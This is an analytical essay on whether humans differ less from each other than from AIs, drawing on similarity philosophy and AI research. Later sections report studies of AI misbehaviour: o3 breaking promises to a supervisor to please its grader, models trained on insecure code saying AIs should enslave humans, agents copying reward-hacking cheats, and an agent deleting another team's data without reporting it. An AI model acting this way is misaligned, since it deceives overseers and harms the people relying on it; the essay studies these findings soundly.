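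Commenters under the post often misunderstood one another. One described a teacher who found it hilarious that a student who had read about the Protestant Reformation pronounced the word "pro-TEST-ant". The commenter saw this as evidence of psychological diversity, because the teacher thought the right pronunciation was obvious and the student had inferred a different one. Another commenter saw the teacher's reaction as evidence of something people have in common, since everybody tends to assume that whatever comes easily to them should come easily to others. Both descriptions fit the story. The teacher wrongly assumed that the student knew what the teacher knew, and most people would recognise the mistake because they have made it too.

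One participant pointed out that everyone already knew humans were not identical, and asked "just how much variation is how much of a problem for what?" The answer depends on the premise, because the amount of variation matters to the relative premise but not to universality. Another commenter came close to the relative premise by picturing a scale that included rocks and lizards as well as humans, and thought Sotala and Yudkowsky could both be right.

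More recent work on cognitive diversity further challenges the idea of a universal human nature. Brigandt (2025), in *Human Cognitive Diversity*, distinguishes research on *difference*, which compares groups, from research on *diversity*, which studies the full variation among individuals. He criticises what he calls typological thinking, where researchers look for a standard type and treat departures from it as unimportant. His main example is the theory that there is a "male brain" and a "female brain". Its defenders accept that many women do not have the supposedly female brain, but still describe their findings in terms of the two types. Modern evolutionary biology instead starts with individuals and treats the average as a statistical summary of them.

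Brigandt makes a related complaint about evolutionary psychologists who believe in a "monomorphic mind", another name for psychic unity. He thinks this belief conflicts with the genetic and other variation that biologists observe. Yudkowsky's post is a good example of this attitude, since it described variation as a "thin froth" above a deep pool of universality.

Brigandt argues partly on ethical grounds. He wants to count conditions such as autism and ADHD as part of normal human diversity, and he rejects accounts of human nature that would make some people less than fully human. His objection makes it harder to defend universality by restricting it to "normal" humans, because anyone who does so must say who is normal and why. The relative premise can include every human being, and it treats people much as Brigandt recommends, as a population of individuals who vary to some degree.

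Including everyone does create a difficulty, most obviously with pity. If some psychopaths feel no pity, an AI cannot feel less than they do, so on this trait an AI without pity is no further from the average person than they are. The relative premise would therefore be false if it meant that, on every trait, every human is closer to every other human than to any AI. It has to be about typical differences, so it matters how rare people without pity are.

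Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 99% of people have an average pity of 10 with a spread of 1, and that the other 1% and an AI feel none. The typical error of self-projection, calculated as before, is about 2 for another human and 10 for the AI. Self-projection would be as accurate for the AI as for another human only if about half of all people felt no pity.

Even then, projection would have failed for only one trait. Someone who wrongly expects mercy from a psychopath can still correctly expect him to get hungry, remember an insult and understand a threat. Human diversity would defeat the relative premise more generally only if people differed from one another about as much as they differ from AIs in most of the traits that matter for predicting behaviour. Sotala, Fost and Brigandt don't try to show this, and it could be true of some AIs and false of others.

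## Small compared with which other minds?

To call human differences small, we need a measure of how far apart two minds are and a set of other minds to compare people with. A different measure or a different set of minds can reverse the conclusion.

### Counting what minds have in common

Counting shared properties is an obvious way to measure similarity, but it may not show that your neighbour is more like you than an AI is. You and your neighbour both had a childhood, get hungry and dislike pain, and an AI might have none of these properties. But you and the AI might both be able to read Portuguese when your neighbour can't, and you also share the property of not being your neighbour. If we can keep adding properties like these, whether the neighbour counts as more similar to you may depend only on where we stop.

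Satosi Watanabe, a physicist, proved in 1969 that the lead disappears if we count everything. He named his result the theorem of the ugly duckling, because it seems to imply that an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans. The proof, which Blumson sets out in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, is general, but three objects are enough to show the idea. Take you, your neighbour and an AI, and treat every possible grouping as a property, namely the property of belonging to that group. There are seven groups:

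- you alone, the neighbour alone, or the AI alone
- you and the neighbour, you and the AI, or the neighbour and the AI
- all three together

You, your neighbour and the AI form three pairs, and each pair shares exactly two groups, the pair itself and the trio. Adding more people or AIs does not break the tie, because with n objects there are 2ⁿ − 1 groups and every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² of them.

Even if "you and the AI" is not a real property, some description probably fits you and the AI but not the neighbour, such as being able to read Portuguese. Logic alone gives no reason to prefer "is human" to that description. Blumson shows that shortening the list of properties doesn't always help. If we remove only the properties that nothing has, all pairs still tie. If we keep only the most specific descriptions, no two different things share any, so all pairs tie at zero. He concludes that some properties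 must count for more than others. Philosophers disagree about whether these weights depend on what matters to somebody or on how "natural" a property is in itself.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman thought judgments of similarity depend on what matters to the person making them. His *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) describes luggage at an airport check-in. A bystander may notice the shape and colour of the bags, but the pilot cares about their weight, and a passenger cares about where a bag is going and whose it is, so each would sort the bags differently. Goodman also imagines three glasses, two with a colourless liquid and one with a bright red liquid. The two colourless ones look most alike, but one contains water and the other hydrochloric acid, while the red one contains water with vegetable dye. Goodman is thirsty, so for his purposes the two glasses of water are more alike.

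We could try to avoid choosing weights by calling one thing more similar to you than another only if it is at least as similar in *every* respect. Marshall (2025), in *Objective overall resemblance*, defends a definition along these lines, and accepts that it may make many things, or even all things, impossible to compare. Your neighbour is more like you in getting hungry and the AI is more like you in reading Portuguese, so on this definition neither is more like you overall. The comparison in the relative premise would then have no answer in this case, so the premise would be neither a strong claim nor a weak one.

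Goodman also argues that, although the future will be like the past, this doesn't help us predict it until we know in what way. We can draw countless curves through a set of measurements on a graph, and wherever the next measurement falls, it will continue one of them. The argument applies to empathy too, because knowing that your neighbour is like you doesn't tell you how he will take an insult unless you know that he is like you in that respect. Goodman suggests that our practice of making predictions may set the standard of similarity, rather than the other way round.

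The argument about AI and empathy can use that standard and count two minds as close when self-projection from one to the other produces small errors. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, similarly proposes that one mind understands how another works if it can accurately predict the other's output. Whether a mind is made of neurons or silicon then matters only as far as it affects what the mind feels, wants or does. Other purposes require weighing similarities differently, so a surgeon who needs a replacement heart valve has good reason to consider a pig closer to a human than any computer is.

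### Judging people among aliens

The psychologist Amos Tversky showed in 1977 that people's judgments of similarity depend on which other options they are given. He asked one group whether Sweden, Poland or Hungary was most similar to Austria, and 49% chose Sweden while 36% chose Hungary. For another group, he replaced Poland with Norway, and only 14% chose Sweden while 60% chose Hungary. He thought the first group had paired Poland with Hungary as eastern countries, which left Sweden to match with Austria, and the second had paired Sweden with Norway as Nordic countries, which left Hungary.

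A simpler explanation for much of this change is that Norway is so like Sweden that it could have split Sweden's vote. Norway received 26%, so the two Nordic countries together had 40%, not far below the 49% Sweden had won alone. Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, repeated the study twice, following plans registered in advance. They found an average effect of 4.75%, about half of Tversky's 9%. Once they ruled out vote-splitting, the effect was only 0.41%, which they could not distinguish from zero. FORRT's public record of replications lists the outcome as mixed in its entry on *Features of similarity*.

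Another of Tversky's experiments is closer to the comparison between people and AIs. People rated how similar neighbouring countries were, such as Italy and Switzerland or Brazil and Uruguay, without having to choose between rivals. Average ratings were higher when a list mixed European and American pairs than when all its pairs came from one continent. Tversky's explanation was that people ignore being European when every country on the list is European, but on a mixed list they count it as something Italy and Switzerland have in common.

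If so, being human should count for little when we compare Hannah Arendt with Benny Hill among other people, and for much more once we add Bostrom's sand-counting AI. That may be part of why Bostrom's example is persuasive. But hearing about the sand-counter would not help Arendt guess what Hill finds funny. Adding a strange mind to the comparison can change how alike two people *seem* without changing how well either can predict the other. For the relative premise, the error people make in predicting each other has to stay the same, and only the error it is compared with should depend on which other minds are in the comparison.

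People can also judge one pair to be both more similar and more different than another. When Tversky asked which pair of countries was more *similar*, 67% chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal. When he asked another group which pair was more *different*, 70% chose the two Germanys again. He proposed that people look for shared features when they judge similarity and for distinguishing features when they judge difference, and his subjects knew plenty of both about the Germanys. We also know a great deal about other people. So when Z. M. Davis called humans both virtually alike and enormously varied, the contrast may have come partly from judging similarity in one case and difference in the other, as well as from using two different scales.

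### Every mind that could exist

The largest possible comparison set is all of mind design space, which Yampolskiy tries to describe mathematically. He assumes that a mind is a kind of program, so it can be represented by a string of binary digits and therefore by a whole number. He then argues that there are infinitely many minds, because copying a mind whose favourite number is N and changing that number to N + 1 produces a new mind, and this can be repeated without end. The roughly 100 billion humans who have ever lived are a finite part of this infinite set, and Yampolskiy calls the differences between them trivial in that context.

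His own proof shows why this does not follow. Suppose the mind we copy is yours. All the copies have your temper, your memories and your fear of heights, so self-projection would predict them almost perfectly, except for their favourite numbers. An infinite set of minds can therefore lie very close to you. The argument from numbers also proves too much, because *any* finite collection is a tiny part of an infinite set. One human, one octopus and the sand-counter would together be as negligible as the whole of humanity, yet those three are not at all alike.

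Yudkowsky's argument about minds described in a trillion bits has a similar limit. It warns against claims about *all* minds, but the number of possible exceptions does not tell us how far a typical mind is from a human one, or whether anybody will build it. (Arguments from what most possible minds want to what real AIs will want need further premises of their own.)

To measure the distances between minds, we need to know what the minds are like. According to Yampolskiy, the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman proposed a way to find out in *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984). Sloman wanted researchers to survey what different minds can do and then explore how different designs would explain those abilities, rather than spend their time dividing the world into things with minds and things without. He also thought that the space contains many discontinuities. If so,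 a smooth map with humans in a small circle could be misleading, since a short step on the map might cross a gap where some ability suddenly appears or vanishes. Yampolskiy also describes Ivan Havel's proposal for a space with one axis for every ability, where some axes are scales and others have only the values yes and no. To measure distance in such a space, somebody must first decide how much a yes-or-no difference on one axis matters relative to a few points on another.

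The lack of an agreed measure also affects Yudkowsky's suggestion that a person may have more in common with a petunia than one AI design has with another. *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* supports this suggestion with the example of ATP synthase, a tiny rotating machine that cells use to make their chemical fuel. It is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria, and has barely changed in two billion years. Once many other genes depend on a gene, almost any change to it breaks something, so natural selection preserves the gene.

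Phil Goetz objected that a shared part such as ATP synthase is only a building block, like the word "the", which appears in both *Hamlet* and a menu. One commenter defended Yudkowsky by pointing out that evolution gets stuck with its old parts, whereas the designer of an AI does not have to reuse anything. That is a reason AIs *could* differ more than living things do, but it does not answer Goetz, who was asking how much a shared part contributes to similarity. Sharing ATP synthase with a petunia helps you predict almost nothing about its behaviour. Two AIs that both answer questions in English would be easier to predict from each other than the petunia would be from you.

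Another commenter asked why two works from different cultures *couldn't* differ as much as *Hamlet* and a menu. That is a fair question about the word "might". If we can choose any two designs from mind design space, some pair surely differs more than a person and a petunia do, whatever proteins the person and the petunia share. Goetz's objection doesn't refute this weak claim, but the claim is only about the most dissimilar pairs. Someone deciding whether to trust their intuitions about a particular AI needs to know about the designs people are likely to choose.

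### The minds people are likely to build

Quintin Pope (2023) argues in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that these designs occupy a surprisingly small region. Pope was answering a podcast interview in which Yudkowsky described the space of minds as a giant sphere with all humans in one tiny corner. Yudkowsky added that people are like cars of the same make and model with the same engine, "just all painted slightly different colors".

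Pope replies that real data with many dimensions almost never fill a sphere. They lie along thin surfaces or strands, with large empty gaps between them. Such data have a low *intrinsic dimension*, which is the number of independent directions in which they vary. For example, locating a point in a room takes three numbers, but locating a point along a thread in that room takes only one.

According to Pope, few learning processes can produce a powerful mind. The human brain and the best AI systems both learn mostly by predicting their data and use a smaller amount of reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. AI researchers were not generally trying to copy the brain, so Pope takes the similarity as a sign that evolution and engineering converged on the same solution. He also thinks that once the learning process and the data are fixed, little else can vary.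 He cites experiments in which researchers joined parts of separately trained networks, and another in which they trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million parameters by adjusting only 40 numbers.

These experiments support a narrower conclusion than the one Pope draws. The classifier had one task and one set of pictures, so we can't infer from its 40 numbers how many ways there are to build a mind. Low intrinsic dimension also doesn't mean that minds are close together, since AIs could vary in only a few ways and still be very far from humans in one of them.

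Pope expects training data to make AIs more like humans than similar learning processes alone would. Developers have few sources of data large enough to train a powerful AI, and most of what they use is human writing, much of it from an archive of web pages called Common Crawl. Pope also expects humans to be widely spread within the region of buildable minds, because people's experiences are diverse and AIs learn from the records people leave. If he is right, the relative premise may be true of possible minds as a whole but false of the buildable ones, which matter most in practice.

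It is less clear that human experience is as diverse as Pope's argument requires. Nearly everyone has had a body, been hungry and depended on adults as a child, but a language model gets only people's written descriptions of these experiences. People's lives may vary widely in the ways their writing records but hardly at all in others.

### Fixed on 37 dimensions out of 40

A commenter under Pope's post accepted his picture of thin surfaces but thought it agreed with Yudkowsky's. Cars that differ only in colour vary on three dimensions, because three numbers specify a colour. Similarly, if minds have 40 intrinsic dimensions and humans are fixed on 37 of them, humans still occupy a small part of the space, even though the space is much simpler than the sphere suggests. The commenter granted that it would be "comically wrong" to imagine 40 million dimensions with humans varying on only three,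 but did not think Yudkowsky had meant that.

To work out how far apart this would put people and AIs, suppose the 40 dimensions are independent and AIs have a variance of 1 on each. Humans also have a variance of 1 on three dimensions, but on the other 37 they are all exactly at the AI average. The average squared distance between two minds is the sum of the average squared differences on each dimension.

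On each of the three dimensions where people vary, the average squared difference is 2, whether we compare two people or a person and an AI, because both members of the pair contribute a variance of 1. On each of the other 37, two people do not differ at all, while a person and an AI differ by 1 on average, because only the AI varies. This gives

two people: 3 × 2 = 6

a person and an AI: 3 × 2 + 37 × 1 = 43

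The typical distance is the square root, so an AI is about √(43 ÷ 6) = 2.7 times as far from a person as another person is. The table shows the results under different assumptions.

| Assumptions | Squared distance between two people | Squared distance between a person and an AI | How many times as far away the AI is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 dimensions, people vary on 3 | 6 | 43 | 2.7 |
| 40 million dimensions, people vary on 3 | 6 | about 40 million | about 2,600 |
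| Only the 3 dimensions on which people vary | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 40 dimensions, people vary on 20 | 40 | 60 | 1.2 |
| As in the first row, but people have a spread of 0.1 on the other 37 | 6.7 | 43.4 | 2.5 |
| As in the first row, but AIs have a spread of only 0.1 on the other 37 | 6 | 6.4 | 1.03 |

The first two rows describe the same people. They differ only in the number of dimensions on which AIs can vary and people do not, and this changes the ratio by a factor of almost a thousand. The third row shows the opposite extreme, where everything we want to predict depends on the three dimensions on which people vary. In that case, an AI is no further from us than another person is.

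The commenter's picture includes something like the universality premise, since everyone is identical on 37 dimensions. But the fifth row shows that the result barely depends on that premise. If people vary a little on all 40 dimensions, no two people have exactly the same settings, yet an AI is still about two and a half times as far away as another person. The relative premise is weaker when people vary a great deal on many dimensions, as in the fourth row. AIs can still vary on twice as many dimensions as people in that case, but an AI is only 1.2 times as far away as another person.

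Pope's reply to the commenter was about the kind of change in the last row. He argued that architecture, meaning the layout of the network, contributes little information to a mind compared with its training data, so training on human data could bring an AI close to people on the dimensions that matter for values and behaviour without reproducing every quirk of the brain. He admitted that "huge gaps" remain between the data that language models learn from and what human brains learn to do. So he and the commenter could agree on the number of dimensions and still disagree about how far AIs will differ from people on the 37.

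The table treats all dimensions as equally important, but for any real purpose some would matter more than others. If each of the 37 counted for only a hundredth as much as each of the other three, the ratio in the first row would fall from 2.7 to 1.03, just as it would if AIs hardly varied on them. If one of the 37 were how much a mind cares about keeping people alive, many readers would want to give it more weight than the rest put together, but research on the shape of the data could not show that they should.

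Jacob Cannell (2023) reached a conclusion like Pope's with a different argument. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, he compares training on human text with *distillation*, a way to copy a neural network without access to its internal workings. Engineers train a second network to reproduce many examples of the first network's inputs and outputs. Human writing is a large collection of outputs from human brains, so Cannell thinks that a model trained on it partly distils human minds. If so, the size of mind design space is "completely irrelevant", because developers do not pick minds from it at random.

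This is a good objection to treating AIs as random points in the space of possible minds. However, distillation rewards a copy for giving the same outputs as the original, but the copy may produce them in a different way. It also has no examples to learn from in situations that nobody has written about. Cannell says only that his argument defeats Yudkowsky's case for expecting such an AI to be unsafe by default. He doesn't claim it would be safe, and he considers AI dangerous partly because humans are.

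### When less of the training comes from people

Pope described AI training as mostly prediction with a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning. Since 2023, developers have used much more reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model produces the attempts itself and the grader is often an automated program, so neither has to resemble anything a person wrote.

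The increase in reinforcement learning counts against only part of what Pope said. The brain uses reinforcement learning too, and when researchers began to apply it throughout a model's training, Pope saw this as another way AI was becoming more like the brain. But his stronger argument was that human data make AIs human-like, and the more a model learns from its own graded attempts, the less that argument applies to it.

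Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied whether this training had made OpenAI's model o3 a *reward-seeker*, a model that bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. This is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker behaves just like a model that cares about what they want, much as Goodman's colourless liquids look the same in the glass.

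To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of the same version of o3 on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. With a version of o3 from late in its reinforcement learning, the copy that believed the grader rewards completion broke the promise 87% of the time, and the copy that believed it rewards honesty did so 9% of the time. With an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of beliefs about the grader therefore grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

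The researchers also varied beliefs about trivial coding preferences, such as which kind of quotation marks somebody prefers. Averaged over 14 coding tests, o3 sided with the grader more often as training went on. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, so it is unlikely that o3 had merely become more responsive to everybody's wishes. The trend was stronger on some tests than on others. These versions of o3 had also received no safety training, so the percentages do not describe the model that OpenAI released.

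*Physics of RL*, a post about a simple mathematical model, suggests why this might happen. A trick that works in one training environment earns reward only there, but the habit of working out what the grader will reward can earn reward almost everywhere. In the model, this reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, provided the training is diverse enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability requires the diversity to rise by roughly the same factor. A commenter on the post noted that the result holds only if what an AI learns in one environment carries over to others.

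Reinforcement learning may also change traits that the grader ignores. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks such traits with the Price equation, a 1970 formula for how natural selection changes gene frequencies. If attempts that show a trait happen to score above average, training can make the trait more common even though nobody meant to reward it. An AI could therefore become less like people in ways its developers never considered, though the equation also allows it to become more like them.

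Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, argued more generally in *The Space of Minds*, a 2025 post, that all animal minds come from one kind of optimisation, in which bodies have to survive among other animals, and that language models come from a very different kind. It includes imitating human text, reinforcement learning on set tasks and competition for users' approval. Karpathy and Pope agree that human text shapes these systems, but they disagree about how much the other pressures matter. Højmark and colleagues' results give some support to Karpathy, since o3 changed a good deal after it had finished learning to predict text.

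Even so, a reward-seeker is not obviously alien. Students write what they think an examiner wants to read, and an employee whose bonus depends on finishing a job may break a promise to finish it. Someone who asked "what would I do if only the mark mattered?" might have predicted the late version of o3 quite well. Højmark and colleagues did not give people the same choice between a promise and a reward, so their figures don't show whether o3 ended up further from a typical employee than employees are from each other.

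## How far do present AI systems fall outside the human range?

Few studies of real AI systems test the relative premise by comparing how much an AI differs from people with how much people differ from one another. Most report only that an AI did something people also do, or something no person would do.

### Mistakes on the same pictures

Vision research provides an early exception. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) asked whether people and image-recognition networks get the same pictures wrong. Two students who both score 75% on an exam may have missed different questions, so equal scores don't show that they think alike.

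Even unrelated observers will agree on some pictures by chance. If each is right about 75% of them, and their mistakes have nothing to do with each other, both will be right about 56% and both wrong about 6%. They will therefore match on roughly 62.5%. Geirhos and colleagues measured how far the real agreement goes beyond this:

error consistency = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

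A score of 0 means that the observers agree no more than chance predicts, and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same pictures. If our two observers match on 75% of the pictures, they score (0.75 − 0.625) ÷ 0.375, or about 0.33.

In the largest test, ten people and a range of networks sorted 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Scores for how closely their mistakes matched averaged 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50, a standard network. Knowing which pictures fooled a person was almost no help in guessing which would fool the network.

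The researchers also tested CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system. It led a benchmark that includes predicting how neurons fire when primates look at pictures. Its score with people was 0.066, no better than ResNet-50's, while the two networks scored 0.711 with each other. So a network can resemble a primate brain internally, by one respectable measure, without making the mistakes people make. Bostrom's comparison of Arendt's and Hill's brains had a similar weakness.

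The relative premise is true on this measure, and testing it didn't require assuming a universal human nature. But the results don't support Yudkowsky's suggestion that two AI designs might have less in common than a human and a petunia. In all three tests with altered pictures, the sixteen standard networks agreed with one another more than people did. The highest agreement score, 0.793, was between a network with 121 layers and one with 18. All the networks had learned from the same collection of photographs, which may be why they made similar errors.

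This result comes from altered pictures. On ordinary photographs, people and networks were both right about 96% of the time, so there were few mistakes to compare. The gap is also partly due to the age of the networks tested. In 2021, Geirhos and other colleagues reported that networks trained on far more images often made more human-like mistakes, although a substantial difference remained.

### Chatbots and the average person

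Language models learn from what people have written, so we might expect them to be more like us than image classifiers are. In 2024, Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues gave ChatGPT a Big Five personality questionnaire and had it play games that economists use to study trust, fairness and cooperation. They compared its responses with those of tens of thousands of people from more than 50 countries. The version based on GPT-4 was statistically indistinguishable from a person chosen at random. When it differed from the average, it tended to be more generous and cooperative.

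That puts a chatbot inside the human range, but the range is wide enough to include systems that aren't much like a person. Suppose a chatbot always gives the average human answer. In the earlier formula for the error of self-projection, the gap between averages and the variance among targets are then both zero. With a human spread of 1, the typical error is √(1 + 0 + 0) = 1, compared with 1.4 for another human, so people using self-projection would predict this chatbot better than they predict each other. But hardly anyone is average in everything, so a person who answered as the chatbot does would be very unusual.

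How closely language models match people in the ultimatum game varies with the model and can depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. In the game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. A player who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, but people often reject low offers as unfair. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) cites several studies in which language models also reject low offers, unless the prompt tells them to act as purely rational maximisers. A person could follow that instruction too, but would probably find it harder to stop minding an insulting offer.

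Personality scores are unstable in a similar way. Aadesh Salecha and colleagues found in 2024 that language models described themselves more flatteringly when they received enough questions at once to make it obvious that they were taking a personality test. People also flatter themselves on such tests, but GPT-4's scores moved by 1.2 human standard deviations, nearly as much as the typical difference between two people chosen at random, which is about 1.4. It therefore makes little sense to ask where such a system falls in the human range without specifying how the questions were presented.

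An AI's similarity to humans also depends on which humans it is compared with. In 2023, Mohammad Atari and colleagues gave GPT questions from an international survey of values. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less GPT's answers resembled those of its people. A Californian and a Pakistani villager who both try self-projection on the same chatbot should therefore expect different results.

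### Traits carried by numbers

Some of the clearest evidence of strangeness concerns how models change during training. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues made a language model favour owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. They removed everything except correctly formatted numbers, then trained a second model on what remained. The second model then named the owl as its favourite animal much more often. They called this *subliminal learning* and found that it could also transmit harmful tendencies.

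The second model picked up the first's fondness for owls from the numbers only when both had started as the same base model or very similar ones. This suggests that the numbers carried traces of the first model's settings, which could affect only a model with nearly the same settings. As far as anyone knows, people don't pick up each other's tastes from unrelated numbers.

A liking for owls is still an ordinary human trait. Someone who met the second model without knowing its past could have understood the preference as easily as they would in a child. Self-projection fails here only for the person who trained the model and wanted to predict how the numbers would affect it.

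Another result from 2025 is harder to classify. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws and did not mention them. The model then gave harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, sometimes saying that AIs should enslave humans. Programmers who pick up careless habits at work don't usually come to hold such views.

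But the effect disappeared when the training examples contained the same insecure code with requests explaining that it was for a computer security class. Similarly, we would trust someone less in general if we learned that they secretly planted flaws in other people's programs, but not if they were preparing a lesson. One explanation is that training made GPT-4o more likely to write as an untrustworthy person would. If so, the link between secret sabotage and general malice came from human writing, and the strange part is how easily training on a narrow task changed the assistant's whole character.

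### Teams that behave like human teams

Two studies from November 2026 report behaviour that seems much more familiar. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of copies of the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500. The instructions asked for a program that would catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient.

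The agents had to choose between catching 95% of sepsis cases and keeping costs down, because no program could do both. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27. That alone costs $108,000, or $1,080 per patient across all 100. Teams of one manager and eight programmers usually chose worse than a single agent did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The drop was about 35 points with two other Claude models and 5 points or less with the remaining two.

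Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from social psychology. In experiments in the 1960s, John Darley and Bibb Latané found that people are less likely to help in an emergency when they think others are present. The AI programmers often worked only on their own modules. They were less likely than a single agent to test the whole program, and less likely to try to fix it if they found that it would miss dying patients. Across all five models, single agents did better by 24 points on average, but the difference fell to 4 points when the researchers controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, discovered the harm and attempted a repair.

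Someone who asked whether they would check the whole system if they had been given an eighth of it might well have predicted the direction of this result, but could not have predicted its size. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. Diffusion of responsibility also explained less of the difference in that task.

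The resemblance to bystanders may also have a different cause. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that developers train agents to follow instructions closely and not to interfere outside their assigned task. A bystander who leaves a stranger on the pavement has had no such training. Both may fail to act because the problem seemed to be somebody else's, but we can't infer a shared motive from the shared outcome.

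*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether cheating spreads among agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. Agents using one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

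Vaid compares this to research on social norms, which has found that people break rules more readily when they see others break them and get away with it. Some details fit that comparison. A warning from an honest agent reduced the number of cheats from 61 out of 80 to 12, and a second warning reduced it to 2.

Other details suggest a less social explanation. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when told in one sentence that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. When Vaid showed single agents a working cheat as an anonymous piece of code, adding that it came from a successful teammate made no difference. An accepted cheat may have spread partly because it showed agents how to pass the faulty test, which every correct solution had failed.

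Neither study gave its tasks to people, so we don't know whether 94% is far above the human figure or close to it, and we can't compare the gap between humans and agents with the differences among humans. These experiments make some AI behaviour look intelligible to us, but they don't show that it falls within the human range.

### Are AIs one kind of mind?

Vaid's agents behaved differently from one another. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. If AIs differ that much, it may be a mistake to ask how far AI as a whole is from people.

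Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, gives a broader comparison. It reports how often each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one example, in which an agent asked to free up space in shared file storage deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and did not report it.

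OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. The developer explains only part of this difference, since two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs. Someone who expected an AI to be about as honest as a conscientious colleague would have been nearly right about GPT-6.2 Astra but badly wrong about Gemini 3.8 Flash.

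But a wide spread in one trait doesn't show that the systems have different designs. People can share one mechanism for aggression and differ in how easily it is triggered, and models could likewise share most of their machinery and differ in how readily they cheat. The image networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested also suggest shared machinery, since their mistakes were more uniform than people's. Those networks had all learned from the same pictures, whereas a tendency to cheat seems to depend on choices that developers make later. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in every one of its capability tests. According to CyberScoop, the institute's researchers saw no link between cheating and capability, and suspected that the cause was how developers train and align their models.

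A single cheating rate may not describe even one model well. In Vaid's experiments, the Claude model was more honest than the OpenAI models, but another 2026 study that Vaid cites found that an earlier Claude model copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. People's honesty also varies with the situation. Finding out whose behaviour varies more would require a test that gave both people and models many different opportunities to cheat, but Gray Swan's benchmark compares only models.

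### The village idiot and Einstein

Intelligence is the only trait for which people have tested something like the relative premise over many decades. Yudkowsky puts a village idiot and Einstein at almost the same point on a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees, with a great deal of room above them. He thinks it is parochial to picture the two near opposite ends of the scale, as most of us do.

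Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) explains why the human range of intelligence seems narrow. Measured by neuron count, differences in brain structure or the work evolution had to do, the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial compared with the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee. If so, an AI that has slowly reached the level of the village idiot should pass Einstein soon afterwards.

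AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history and future of AI, has examined how long AI takes to cross the range of human performance in games. Its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses Elo ratings, which rise when a player wins and fall when a player loses. A human beginner has a rating of about 800, and the highest any human had reached was 2,882. Grace (2020) did the same for Go in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, and Korzekwa (2020) did so for the computer game StarCraft.

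| Game | From first attempt to human beginner | From human beginner to superhuman |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 years | about 49 years (1957 to 2006) |
| Go | less than 19 years | more than 30 years (before 1987 to 2017) |
| StarCraft | about 0 years | about 21 years (1998 to 2018) |

This is close to the opposite of what Yudkowsky's line suggests. Programs could play chess at a beginner's level almost as soon as they could play at all, but took another half century to pass the world champion. On average, they improved about as fast within the human range as above it. The best program's rating rose from about 800 in 1957 to 2,902 in 2006, an average of 43 points a year, and then to 3,558 in 2020, an average of 47 points a year.

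The early figures are rough. The rating for 1957 comes from a diagram whose sources AI Impacts could not find, and another estimate puts a machine's rating at over 1,000 in about 1950. Games may also be unusual. Computers took only 3 years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one at recognising objects in photographs, according to AI Impacts (2020).

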